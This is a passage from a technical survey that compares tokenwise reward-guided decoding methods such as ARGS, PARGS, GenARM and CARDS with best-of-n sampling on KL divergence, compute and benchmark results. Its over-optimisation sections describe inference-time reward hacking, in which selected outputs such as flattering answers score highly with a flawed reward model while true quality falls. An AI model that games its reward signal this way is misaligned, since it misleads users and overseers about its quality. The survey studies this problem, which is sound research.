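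A method that wins more often at the same distance from the base model can also need more samples. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with drawing responses until one reaches a reward threshold. If a quarter of the base model's responses meet the threshold, the threshold method takes four samples on average, moves log 4 = 1.39 nats from the base model, and beats a fresh base-model sample 87.5% of the time. Best-of-10 moves about as far and wins about 91% of the time, but it needs ten samples. Best-of-4 wins only 80% of the time.

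### How guidance drifts with length

With guidance, the whole response's divergence from the base model is the sum of the average divergences at each token. At 0.05 nats per token, that is 5 nats for a 100-token response and 25 nats for a 500-token response. Best-of-n needs about 400 samples before the upper limit on its divergence reaches 5 nats.

The divergence also adds up when best-of-n selects short blocks one after another. Mudgal and colleagues show that it is at most the value from the best-of-n formula times the number of blocks.

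With weak guidance, the divergence at one token is approximately

$$\frac{\beta^2}{2}\times \text{variance of the sibling scores}$$

where the variance weights each sibling token by its base probability. At β = 1.5, a standard deviation of 0.21 reward points between siblings is enough to produce 0.05 nats. Doubling β roughly quadruples the divergence.

The formula counts the reward model's mistakes the same way as real differences in quality. In the earlier example of a scorer with noise of 0.5 points, independent noise alone would add about 0.28 nats per token, or 28 nats over 100 tokens. This would move the text very far from what the base model would write without improving it. These figures would be lower if siblings shared some of the noise.

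The job-interview example shows how stronger guidance affects one choice among three candidate tokens, of which "practise" had the highest reward. The last two columns assume that a response contains ten identical choices and that its other tokens don't change.

| Guidance strength β | Probability of "practise" | Average reward of the extended prefix | Divergence over ten choices (nats) | Best-of-n with the same upper limit |
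|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.52 | 0 | n = 1 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.58 | 0.16 | n just under 2 |
| 1.5 | 54% | 0.71 | 1.39 | n ≈ 10 |
| 3 | 74% | 0.85 | 4.56 | n ≈ 260 |
| 5 | 89% | 0.95 | 8.20 | n ≈ 9,900 |

At β = 1.5, ten choices move the text about as far from the base model as best-of-10 can. Going from β = 3 to β = 5 adds only 0.10 points of reward per choice but nearly doubles the divergence, and at β = 5 the decoder picks the same word almost every time. Strengthening the guidance therefore adds less and less reward while reducing variety more and more, even when every score is correct.

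It can be reasonable for a method to move further from the base model as answers get longer. An answer that should be polite throughout may need small changes in every sentence, and 1.40 nats spread over 500 tokens is less than 0.003 nats per token. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows, for simplified language models, that best-of-n needs about e^(mδ) samples to match the best distribution that moves δ nats per token over m tokens. At 0.05 nats per token, that is about 150 samples for 100 tokens and 70 billion for 500. Guidance can make changes of this size in a single pass, which improves the output if the scores are right but harms it if they are wrong.

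### Over-optimisation

As the output moves further from the base model, its reward score can depend more on the reward model's mistakes. Over-optimisation occurs when that score keeps rising but the quality people care about falls.

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, used the proxies to select or fine-tune, and scored the results with the gold model. For best-of-n, the gain in gold reward followed

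$$R = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

where a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at twice that value of d, or four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it with up to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats from the base model.

If the gain from some reward model peaked at 4 nats, best-of-n would reach the peak at about n = 150. It would lose the whole gain at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples. Few people would draw that many, so the computation needed for sampling gives best-of-n some protection against over-optimizing its reward model. Guidance at 0.05 nats per token reaches 4 nats after 80 tokens and 16 nats after 320, with no extra computation per token.

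Guidance may still have some benefit after 320 tokens, because KL divergence shows how far a method could have gone wrong rather than how much damage it has done. Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise, and its gold reward peaked higher. Changes unrelated to reward, like the drift towards the token a in the earlier example, also add divergence without making the output better or worse.

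#### Why more selection can make answers worse

Random noise in the scores does not explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher proxy score still means a higher gold reward on average. If the true values have a standard deviation of 2 and the noise has one of 0.5, as in the earlier scorer, 94% of any gain in proxy reward is real and the rest is noise, no matter how large n is.

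The gold reward falls only if the reward model badly overrates some of the responses it scores highest. If one response in 1,000 is poor but gets the top score, perhaps because it flatters the user, the chance that best-of-n returns such a response is about 1% at n = 10, 10% at n = 100 and 63% at n = 1,000. The benefit of extra samples shrinks as n grows, so the average quality eventually starts to drop. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n. The case of normal noise shows that this is not true for every reward model, but the pattern is common in experiments.

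Guidance can produce flawed responses that best-of-n would almost never produce. A flattering answer with a base probability of one in a billion appears in at most one in 100 million best-of-10 outputs. If guidance multiplies the probability of 20 of its tokens by 1.78 each, as it did for "practise" at β = 1.5, the answer becomes about 100,000 times as likely. This happens only if the reward model favours the flattering tokens while the text is unfinished, which it may not do.

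#### More preference data helps slowly

Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with newer models and asked how far it is safe to move from the base model for a given amount of preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, each trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward for each proxy.

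Their theory predicts that this peak grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the prediction fitted the results with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for the square root of M and 0.571 for M itself. Plain log M fitted nearly as well, at 0.990, so the exact shape is uncertain, but the growth is clearly slow. The fit was only a little worse when they added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

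The same theory implies that the useful divergence from the base model grows with log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify moving only 2.3 nats further. Aouad and colleagues did not test whether this carries over to tokenwise guidance. If it did, 2.3 nats would allow guidance on 46 more tokens at 0.05 nats each. A decoder with a fixed limit on total divergence would instead have to guide long answers more gently. Because the divergence per token grows with the square of β, an answer five times as long would need β to be about 2.2 times smaller.

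### A pessimistic alternative to best-of-n

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) gives guarantees for best-of-n when the reward model is imperfect. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's responses. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as it is under the base model, so the mean squared error among the responses it returns is at most nε², and the average error is at most ε√n. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound on the average error is 0.2 at n = 4. At n = 100 it is 1, the entire range of the reward, so it no longer guarantees anything.

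Too few samples are a problem as well, because they may not include a good response. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, Huang and colleagues bound the shortfall from a good comparison policy by

$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

where C is an average version of sequence-level coverage. The first term falls as n grows and the second rises, so the best n lies in between, at around (C/ε)^(2/3). In some cases the second term is unavoidable, and then no choice of n does as well as the best possible method. Halving the reward model's error reduces the guaranteed shortfall of best-of-n by a factor of about 1.6, compared with 2 for the best method.

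Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, separates the number of samples from the strength of selection. It aims to return each response with probability

$$\pi(y\mid x)\,\max\!\left\{0,\ \frac{r(x,y)-\lambda}{b}\right\}$$

Here b sets the amount of caution, and λ is a cut-off that makes the probabilities sum to one. The algorithm draws n responses and uses their rewards to estimate λ. It then goes through the responses, accepting each with probability proportional to how far its reward exceeds λ, and returns the first one it accepts.

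A response's probability now rises linearly with its reward, which limits the effect of one inflated score. With rewards between 0 and 1 and b = 0.1, the ideal version of the method never makes a response more than 11 times as likely as it is under the base model. The flattering response that the base model writes once in 1,000 times would make up at most 1.1% of outputs, even with a million samples.

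The RLHF target distribution has a much looser limit, because it multiplies the base model's probabilities by exp(β × reward). At β = 10, which puts the same weight of 0.1 on its penalty, a response with a reward of 1 can become up to 22,000 times as likely as under the base model. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this distribution can fall short of the best guarantee at every β. Perfect tokenwise guidance samples from this distribution, so even accurate prefix scores would reproduce the reward model's mistakes about finished text and would not prevent over-optimisation.

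Huang and colleagues tested both methods with Phi-3-Mini as the base model and four reward models of different sizes. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over the base model on school mathematics (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH), with up to 8,192 samples per question.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
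| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 0.9 ± 0.9 | 3.3 ± 4.0 | 3.4 ± 3.8 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 5.6 ± 0.9 | 15.4 ± 4.3 | 18.4 ± 4.0 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 12.0 ± 0.9 | 41.7 ± 4.4 | 41.5 ± 4.3 |
| Armo-RM (7B) | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 12.4 ± 0.9 | 21.7 ± 4.2 | 26.7 ± 4.0 |

With the weakest reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers to a GSM8K question was worse than choosing one at random. With the two largest reward models, best-of-n gave a lift of 12% to 13% at the same n, so a large n can still help if the reward model is good enough.

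The advantage of pessimism is modest, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that many of the differences are not statistically significant. They also tuned b for each case but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n, where a smaller n could have avoided some of the decline. They attribute the small gap to the tasks being pass-or-fail. Every correct answer then has the same coverage ratio, 1/p, and their theory predicts that best-of-n is close to optimal if n is well chosen.

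*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall for best-of-n on GSM8K. With the paper's remedy, another form of pessimism, results kept improving as n grew.

### Experiments that vary the strength

Aouad and colleagues also varied β directly, weighting the 8,192 complete responses to each prompt as in soft best-of-n. The best gold reward grew with the amount of preference data in the same way as under best-of-n, with an R² of 0.991 for the smallest proxy. This suggests the reward model's training data limits the achievable gain whether the selection is hard or soft.

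Softer selection can help a little. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft best-of-n with 75 candidates on models that control robots. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The better values of β raised this by about 8 to 9 points, but β = 0.5 lost most of the gain because selection became nearly random. No single value was best on both safety and task measures for every type of scoring error.

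Both experiments chose among finished candidates. The ARGS experiments guided every token, but the reward that rose and fell in them was scored only by the reward model that guided the text. Mudgal and colleagues ran a more informative test. They varied the strength of their prefix scorer, measured the divergence from the base model, and had a larger language model, PaLM 2-L, compare the guided responses with unguided ones. They concentrated on divergences below 10 nats because they expected heavy over-optimisation beyond that point.

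Tokenwise guidance gave more reward than fine-tuning with DPO or the related method IPO, at the same divergence from the base model, when the reward was the length of the response. For helpful and harmless dialogue, tokenwise guidance improved little on the other methods, and best-of-n had the highest win rates at a given divergence.

Length can be measured exactly, and a model can learn to predict it fairly well from unfinished text, but helpfulness is harder. On 1,500 test pairs of complete responses, the original reward model agreed with the human preference 71% of the time, while the two prefix scorers that Mudgal and colleagues trained from it agreed only 63% of the time. The guided decoder therefore used a noticeably less accurate scorer than best-of-n did, even on finished text, and increasing the guidance strength could not make up for that.

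## Tests against best-of-n on summaries, dialogue and translation

Rashid and colleagues made the most direct comparison of tokenwise guidance with best-of-n on preference tasks in their 2024 paper proposing PARGS, the form of guidance whose reward model also trains on prefixes. Best-of-n did clearly better on dialogue and general instructions, and PARGS did slightly better on summaries. However, the two methods used different amounts of compute, and most comparisons on newer models have the same problem.

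### Three tasks, ten samples

The base model for summaries was GPT2-large, fine-tuned on Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Llama-2-7b answered HH dialogue prompts, and Zephyr-7B followed general instructions from UltraFeedback. All three are old models, GPT2-large from 2019 and the other two from 2023. The reward models were smaller than the base models. PARGS used DeBERTa-v3-large for summaries, a DeBERTa-v3 model about 20 times smaller than Llama-2-7b for dialogue, and Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion parameters, for UltraFeedback.

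Best-of-n drew ten responses per prompt from the base model. The table gives average rewards over 100 test prompts, with standard errors. The scores come from a held-out reward model trained on complete responses.

| Method | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided top-k sampling | −0.11 ± 0.28 | −1.42 ± 0.21 | −0.18 ± 0.12 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.32 ± 0.33 | −1.08 ± 0.21 | −0.04 ± 0.01 |
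| ARGS | 1.57 ± 0.21 | −0.97 ± 0.19 | 0.01 ± 0.12 |
| PARGS, greedy | 2.06 ± 0.20 | −0.97 ± 0.18 | 0.21 ± 0.12 |
| PARGS, sampling | 2.36 ± 0.20 | −0.88 ± 0.19 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 ± 0.19 | 0.17 ± 0.18 | 1.15 ± 0.08 |
| DPO | 0.81 ± 0.26 | −0.79 ± 0.31 | −0.57 ± 0.09 |
| PPO | 2.41 ± 0.23 | – | – |

On both HH and UltraFeedback, best-of-10 led ARGS by 1.14 points. Training the reward model on prefixes, as PARGS does, narrowed that gap by only 0.09 points on HH and 0.20 on UltraFeedback. Arbitrary prefix scores therefore cannot be the only reason guidance trails best-of-n, unless PARGS corrects them poorly.

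Prefix training helped much more on TL;DR, where PARGS beat ARGS by 0.79 points. Guidance may have done better there because summaries are short, so errors accumulate over fewer tokens, or because GPT2-large is a weak model whose ten samples may not include a good one. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

GPT-4 also compared the responses in pairs, in random order. Against best-of-10, PARGS had these results:

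| Task | PARGS wins | Ties | PARGS losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| HH | 36% | 11% | 53% |
| UltraFeedback | 29% | 19% | 52% |

If GPT-4 judged 100 prompts per task, two equally good methods would produce a split of 55 to 45 or wider about 37% of the time. Leaving out ties, they would produce a split at least as wide as the one observed on HH about 9% of the time, and on UltraFeedback about 1.5% of the time. Best-of-10's lead on UltraFeedback is therefore the only one of the three that GPT-4's verdicts support with much confidence.

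### Which reward model picked the winner

Rashid and colleagues say that best-of-n returned the best response "according to the reward model", but they don't specify which of their reward models they used. If they used the held-out model both to choose the responses and to score them, best-of-10 had an advantage that PARGS lacked.

That advantage can be large. In *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) ran best-of-1,024 using either UltraRM or Eurus to select the output, and scored the results with UltraRM in both cases. With Llama-3-8B on HH, the average reward was −2.62 when UltraRM selected and −5.02 when Eurus did. Across three base models and two datasets, switching to Eurus lowered the score by between 0.6 and 4.0 points. The effect should be smaller with ten samples, and the reward scales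 differ between the papers, but best-of-10's lead of about one point could shrink noticeably.

Best-of-10's lead on HH and UltraFeedback would probably remain if a different model scored the responses. GPT-4 took no part in choosing them and also preferred best-of-10 on both datasets. On TL;DR, PARGS scored higher even though the same model may have both selected and scored the best-of-10 responses, so the scores may understate PARGS's lead.

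### A gap of 0.16 points

PARGS leads by 0.16 on TL;DR, and Rashid and colleagues report a p-value of 0.008, which stays below 0.05 after a correction for the five comparisons they tested on this task. But if the two sets of scores were independent, the lead would have a standard error of 0.28, and chance alone would produce a lead of 0.16 or more 28% of the time.

The p-value comes from a paired test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It ranks the per-prompt differences between the two methods' scores by size, and checks whether the positive differences have a higher total rank than the negative ones. Pairing removes the variation between prompts, because a post that is easy to summarise raises both scores.

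Pairing alone probably doesn't explain this p-value. In an ordinary paired test of averages, a gap of 0.16 would reach it only if the two methods' scores had a correlation of about 0.94 across prompts. The use of ranks is a more likely explanation, since ranks limit the influence of very large differences. PARGS may have won many prompts by modest margins and lost a few by wide ones, which would give it a small lead on average and a clear lead in ranks.

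The p-values for HH are harder to explain. The tests appear to be one-sided, so a method that beats PARGS should have a p-value close to 1. DPO led PARGS by only 0.09 points but has a p-value of 0.99. That could happen if DPO usually did better but occasionally failed badly, which would fit its large standard error. Best-of-10 led by 1.05 points, about four times the unpaired standard error, but has a p-value of only 0.89, which the reported averages don't obviously explain.

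PARGS also needs a well-chosen guidance strength. In a separate test on summaries, with ten candidates per step, the average reward changed as follows:

| β | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −0.02 | 3.35 | 3.88 | 3.88 | 2.65 |

The fall of 1.23 points between β = 2.0 and β = 2.5 is far larger than PARGS's lead over best-of-10, although these figures are not directly comparable with the main results, where PARGS scored 2.36. The best guidance strength also varies between experiments. *LLMdoctor* (2026) used ARGS as a baseline with a reward weight of 1.5 on HH, but cut the weight to 0.4 in experiments where small models guided larger ones, to keep ARGS from producing incoherent text.

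### Reward scores and GPT-4's verdicts

The held-out reward model and GPT-4 almost always agreed on which method was better. Rashid and colleagues report both measures for 15 comparisons between PARGS and another method, five on each task. In 14 of them, GPT-4 more often preferred the method with the higher average reward. The exception is PPO on TL;DR, where PPO's average reward was 0.05 points higher than PARGS's, but GPT-4 preferred PARGS 56% of the time.

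The two measures matched much less closely on the size of the differences. On TL;DR, PARGS's reward was 1.55 points higher than DPO's, and PARGS won 59% of GPT-4's comparisons. Its reward was only 0.79 higher than ARGS's, but it won 73% of those comparisons. On HH, DPO's average reward was only 0.09 higher than PARGS's, but GPT-4 preferred DPO 59% of the time and PARGS 27%. For dialogue, GPT-4 was told to rate the level of detail as well as helpfulness and harmlessness, so a more detailed answer could win without a higher reward.

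Kanai and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they compared best-of-1,024 with their own method, AISP. AISP generates complete responses in rounds and shifts the language model's internal states towards those that led to high rewards. With Llama-3-8B and UltraRM on SHP, a dataset of human preferences, AISP's average reward was 0.99 points higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, AISP would win 73% of comparisons if it led by that much on every prompt, but GPT-4 preferred AISP 51% of the time and best-of-n 42%.

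Theoretical results also depend on the measure. Earlier analyses found best-of-n suboptimal for expected reward, but Sriraman and Block prove that previously proposed approaches are suboptimal for win rate.

Rashid and colleagues also asked six people to rate UltraFeedback responses without knowing which method had produced them. PARGS won 45% of comparisons with ARGS and tied 50%. It won 50% and tied 20% against controlled decoding, and won 60% and tied 25% against DPO. There were only 20 evaluations, so the result against ARGS was nine wins, ten ties and one loss. The human study did not include best-of-n, which had beaten PARGS on this dataset.

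### Translation

For English-to-German translation, Rashid and colleagues used Gemma-2b as both the base model and the reward model. The preference data were post-edits, in which a person corrects a translation and the corrected version counts as preferred. They measured quality with BLEU, which compares a translation's words and phrases with those of a reference translation.

| Method | BLEU |
|---|---|
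| Greedy decoding, no guidance | 31.7 ± 3.6 |
| ARGS | 29.4 ± 3.4 |
| PARGS, greedy | 33.2 ± 3.5 |

This is the clearest case in the paper of guidance appearing to make the output worse than no guidance. But the error ranges overlap heavily, and the differences of −2.3 and +1.5 are both smaller than the error on any single score. A paired test on the same sentences might show a difference between the methods, but the paper doesn't report one for translation.

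Post-edits suit PARGS unusually well because an editor who changes only what is wrong leaves the text before the first error alone. The original and edited versions then share a prefix and diverge at the word that needed correcting, so the label on that pair of sibling tokens reflects the tokens themselves rather than the text that follows.

The translation experiment did not include best-of-n. *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a related translation test with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in which the best of several randomly sampled ARGS outputs was no better than a single greedy ARGS output. The number of samples was based on the average number of tokens that two more compute-intensive methods needed per translation. Because all the candidates were guided, the result doesn't show how ordinary best-of-n would have done, but it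 does suggest that choosing among finished responses adds little when guidance has already shaped every candidate.

### How much compute each method used

Best-of-10 writes ten responses where PARGS writes one, but PARGS makes ten reward-model calls for every token. Rashid and colleagues estimated the cost of each in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. Processing one token takes about two operations per model parameter, so with k candidates per step, the extra cost of guidance relative to unguided generation is

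$$\frac{k \times \text{reward-model parameters}}{\text{base-model parameters}}$$

Without their token embeddings, GPT2-large has about 708 million parameters and DeBERTa-v3-large about 302 million, so the overhead is 10 × 302/708, or 4.3 times the base model's compute. With the much larger Llama-2-7b as the base model, the overhead is only 0.47 times. For best-of-10, it is always 9 times. In *Merge and Guide* (2025), Xie, Zhang and colleagues say that methods like ARGS raise compute nearly k-fold. This is about right when the reward model is as large as the base model, but far too high when it is 20 times smaller.

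Counting the base model's own work, PARGS uses about as much compute as 5.3 unguided responses on TL;DR, 1.5 on HH and, by the same formula, 2.9 on UltraFeedback. By these estimates, best-of-10 used about two to seven times as much compute as PARGS.

Nobody ran best-of-n at the smaller values of n, but its rewards can be roughly estimated. If rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of ten samples is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of five 1.16, the best of three 0.85 and the best of two 0.56. The estimates in the table are best-of-10's gain over top-k sampling, scaled down in those proportions. The HH estimate is for best-of-2 on half the prompts and a single sample on the rest.

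| Task | Samples at equal FLOPs | Estimated best-of-n reward | ARGS | PARGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 5 | 1.64 | 1.57 | 2.36 |
| HH | 1.5 | −1.13 | −0.97 | −0.88 |
| UltraFeedback | 3 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

With equal compute, PARGS would clearly lead on TL;DR, but its lead on HH would be small and well within the margin of error. Best-of-n would still win on UltraFeedback. The figure of 9 slightly favours best-of-n because it leaves out the compute needed to score the ten finished responses, but even best-of-2 would reach about 0.31 on UltraFeedback.

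#### Rereading the prefix

These estimates assume that each reward call processes only one new token. That is realistic for reward models that process text from left to right, such as Phi-1.5 and the one Deng and Raffel used, because they can store their computations for the prefix and reuse them. DeBERTa processes text in both directions, so adding a token changes its representations of all the earlier ones, and it has to process the whole text again at every call.

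For a 300-token Reddit post and a 50-token summary, PARGS makes 500 reward calls averaging about 325 tokens each, or roughly 163,000 tokens in total. Best-of-10 scores ten finished texts of 350 tokens each, or 3,500 tokens in total. PARGS then needs about 30 times as many operations as best-of-10 across both models, instead of about half as many.

The published comparison therefore does not show which method performs better with a fixed amount of compute. Best-of-n performs better in the UltraFeedback estimate, which is the most reliable of the three because its reward model can reuse earlier computation.

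### How long the user waits

Waiting time depends on how many operations can run in parallel, as well as on their total number. Guidance must run sequentially because the base model cannot propose the next token until the reward model has scored the candidates for the current one. The ten candidates can share a batch, but a 50-token summary still requires 50 rounds, each running the base model and then the reward model. Best-of-n can generate all its responses in parallel and score them together at the end. A graphics processor generating a single response spends much of its time loading the model's weights from memory, so adding a few more responses to the batch often adds little delay.

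Kanai and colleagues measured 7.7 seconds for best-of-32 on one A100 processor, with 128-token responses, an 8-billion-parameter base model and a 13-billion-parameter reward model. Rashid and colleagues reported in 2025 that existing guidance methods took 19.4 seconds per summary with much smaller models. The hardware and software differ, so these times can be compared only roughly.

When best-of-n samples responses in parallel, each one needs memory for its stored prefix, and on a busy server the extra samples leave less capacity for other users. Best-of-n also can't show the user anything until every candidate is finished, whereas a guided response can appear word by word.

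### Newer models

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, from June 2026, compares greedy ARGS with best-of-64 at nearly equal running time. Both were baselines for another method, so a win for either would not have helped the paper's case. It paired Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a less powerful 3-billion-parameter reward model. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored the HH responses. A separate safety test measured the share of attacks that succeeded when attackers began the model's answer with harmful text.

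| Measure | Unguided | ARGS | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH score, 8B | 8.03 | 8.12 | 8.67 |
| HH score, 3B | 7.66 | 8.09 | 8.11 |
| Successful attacks, 8B | 54.0% | 43.1% | 34.3% |
| Successful attacks, 3B | 67.8% | 64.8% | 65.9% |

With the 8B models, ARGS took 212 minutes on 100 HH prompts and improved the score by 0.09 points. Best-of-64 took 201 minutes and improved it by 0.64 points. With the 3B models, the two methods were practically tied on both time and score improvement.

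The two methods took equal time but used different amounts of compute. ARGS needed about as many operations as generating 11 unguided responses, if it considered ten candidates per step and both 8B models reused their earlier computations. Best-of-64 needed about as many as generating 128, including the scoring. Measured by compute, the tie between the 3B models is a good result for guidance.

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* also reports accuracy on multiple-choice questions. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the 8B models scored 92.0% with ARGS and 92.8% with best-of-64, and ARGS took about 40% less time. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test covering many subjects, the scores were 51.4% and 52.5%, and ARGS was slightly slower. As the number of samples increased from 2 to 48 on the MMLU-Pro validation questions, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell, while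 its reward kept rising.

ARGS did much worse in the experiments by Kanai and colleagues, which covered Llama-3-8B, Vicuna-7B and Gemma3-4B. Best-of-1,024 had a higher average reward in all 12 combinations of dataset, base model and reward model, by between 1.6 and 10.2 points. Six of those combinations used Eurus for guidance and selection and UltraRM for scoring, so best-of-n's advantage did not depend on using the same reward model to select and score responses. But the comparison was very uneven, because best-of-n generated 1,024 responses for each guided one. With ten candidates per step and a 13-billion-parameter reward model, one ARGS response from Llama-3-8B would take about as much compute as 17 unguided responses.

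Kanai and colleagues attribute ARGS's poor results to a reward model designed for complete responses. But RE-Control, which uses a trained value function to adjust the base model's internal state at every token, also lost to best-of-1,024 in all 12 combinations they tested.

The July 2026 comparison by Chittepu and colleagues, in which best-of-n beat the other inference-time methods, has a different limitation. They subtract a penalty for harmful content from the reward and set its size using complete responses sampled from the base model. The penalty corresponds to the solution of their original safety problem for sequence-level sampling, but they describe it as a heuristic for tokenwise guidance. Although they point out that tokenwise methods already depend on the same kind of approximation, the penalty could still suit best-of-n better.

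GenARM's win over best-of-16 on AlpacaEval 2 is the strongest result in favour of guidance, and it is more impressive because GenARM uses much less compute. Its reward model scores the whole vocabulary in one call per token, so when the base and reward models each have 7 billion parameters, a guided response takes about twice the compute of an unguided one. With a 70-billion-parameter base model, it takes about 1.1 times as much. Best-of-16 takes at least 16 times as much in either case.

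Best-of-16 used a different reward model from GenARM's. A fairer test would sample two unguided responses from the 7-billion-parameter model and choose between them with GenARM's reward model, which can also score complete responses. This would take about twice GenARM's compute and would show how much of the advantage comes from guiding each token.

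## Scoring longer blocks and resampling candidates

Blockwise best-of-n falls between tokenwise guidance and best-of-n. The base model generates several candidate blocks of M tokens from the same prefix. A scorer rates the prefix with each block added, and the decoder keeps the highest-scoring block and repeats until the response ends. The method is a form of tokenwise guidance when M = 1 and ordinary best-of-n when M is the length of the whole response.

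### What longer blocks gain and lose

A 128-token response takes 128 choices at one token per block, but only four at 32 tokens per block. Making fewer choices leaves fewer chances for errors to accumulate. With ten candidates per choice, it also reduces the number of reward scores from 1,280 to 40. Candidate blocks differ from each other more than candidate tokens do, and a long block is more likely to include a finished sentence, which is closer to the text the reward model was trained on.

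Choosing among sampled blocks gives less control than guiding each token. If the base model writes a good 32-token block only once in a thousand attempts, ten candidates will miss it 99% of the time, whereas accurate tokenwise guidance could build it one token at a time.

A simple model illustrates both effects. Suppose the true reward of a 128-token response is the sum of small, independent contributions from its tokens, and that this total has a standard deviation of 2 across the base model's responses. Suppose also that the scorer adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each candidate's score, and that the decoder always keeps the highest-scoring of ten candidates.

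| Block length | Choices | Gain in true reward | Largest possible divergence (nats) | Gain relative to a perfect scorer at equal divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 11.6 | 180 | 33% |
| 8 | 16 | 8.7 | 22 | 71% |
| 32 | 4 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 89% |
| 128 | 1 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 97% |

The last column is the standard deviation of the candidate blocks' true values divided by that of their noisy scores. For single tokens, the true values vary by only 0.18, so the choice depends mostly on noise.

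All four settings generate 1,280 tokens. Short blocks get more reward, but they move the text much further from the base model, and noise in the reward scores drives much of that movement. This simplified model also favors short blocks because it assumes the same noise at every block length, although text that stops mid-sentence is probably harder to score. Real rewards are also less additive than the model assumes.

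### Blockwise controlled decoding

Mudgal and colleagues also tested blocks in their controlled-decoding experiments, again plotting results against KL divergence from the base model.

When the reward was the length of the response, blockwise decoding with six candidates per block matched best-of-50 on both length and divergence. This result is the basis for the claim that blockwise decoding can reach the same reward with up to ten times fewer samples. The match is consistent with the divergence formula, which bounds divergence at 0.96 nats per block for six candidates and 2.93 nats for best-of-50, so the two bounds are equal for a response of about three blocks. Blockwise decoding generates about as many tokens as ordinary best-of-n with the same number of candidates, so using six candidates instead of 50 did reduce compute.

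However, length is an easy reward to predict from unfinished text. On helpful and harmless dialogue, blockwise decoding gave a substantial improvement, compared with little from tokenwise guidance, but it still fell short of best-of-n at the same divergence. It also fell short of best-of-n on summaries of Reddit posts. The experiments on human preferences therefore don't support the tenfold saving.

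Comparing methods at equal divergence does not equalize their compute, however. On dialogue, Mudgal and colleagues also applied blockwise decoding and best-of-n, with four candidates each, to a model already fine-tuned with DPO, and the two methods performed about equally well.

The performance of blockwise decoding depends on block length and on how the scorer is trained. On dialogue, shorter blocks generally gave lower win rates at the same divergence, as the simple model predicts. Mudgal and colleagues did not try blocks longer than 32 tokens because the savings over best-of-n would disappear. On the length task, a scorer trained to agree with its own scores for one-token extensions matched best-of-n, but one trained directly on final rewards did not. The second scorer's predictions were much noisier, and Mudgal and colleagues suspect that this is why it did worse.

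### CARDS and blocks of varying length

A fixed block length often cuts a sentence in half. CARDS, the method of Li and colleagues, instead ends a block where the base model's next-token entropy is high:

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log \pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

When the entropy H reaches a threshold, the block ends at the previous token. Li and colleagues used a threshold of 3.0 for a Llama 7B model, which is the entropy of a choice among about 20 equally likely tokens. For Mistral 7B they used 2.0, which corresponds to about seven tokens. They also capped block length, for example at 32 tokens.

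The decoder then accepts or rejects the block by comparing the reward r of the extended prefix with a target τ:

$$P(\text{accept}) = \min\{1,\ \exp(\beta\,(r-\tau))\}$$

If the method rejects a block, the base model writes another from the same prefix. The target score starts halfway between the prompt's score and the final goal, then rises steadily through the response because longer prefixes tend to score higher. With a prompt score of 2.5 and a goal of 8.5, for example, the target starts at 5.5 and reaches 7.0 halfway through. Li and colleagues set β to about 1.43, so a block that scores 6.0 at the halfway point has a 24% chance of acceptance.

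CARDS accepts every block that scores above the target score, whether by one point or five. It therefore does not sample exactly from the target distribution, but inflating a block's score past the target gives the block no further advantage, which offers some protection against reward hacking.

#### Results against ARGS and best-of-20

The table gives results on HH dialogue. GPT-4 and Claude 3 rated the responses from 1 to 10, and the times are for 100 responses.

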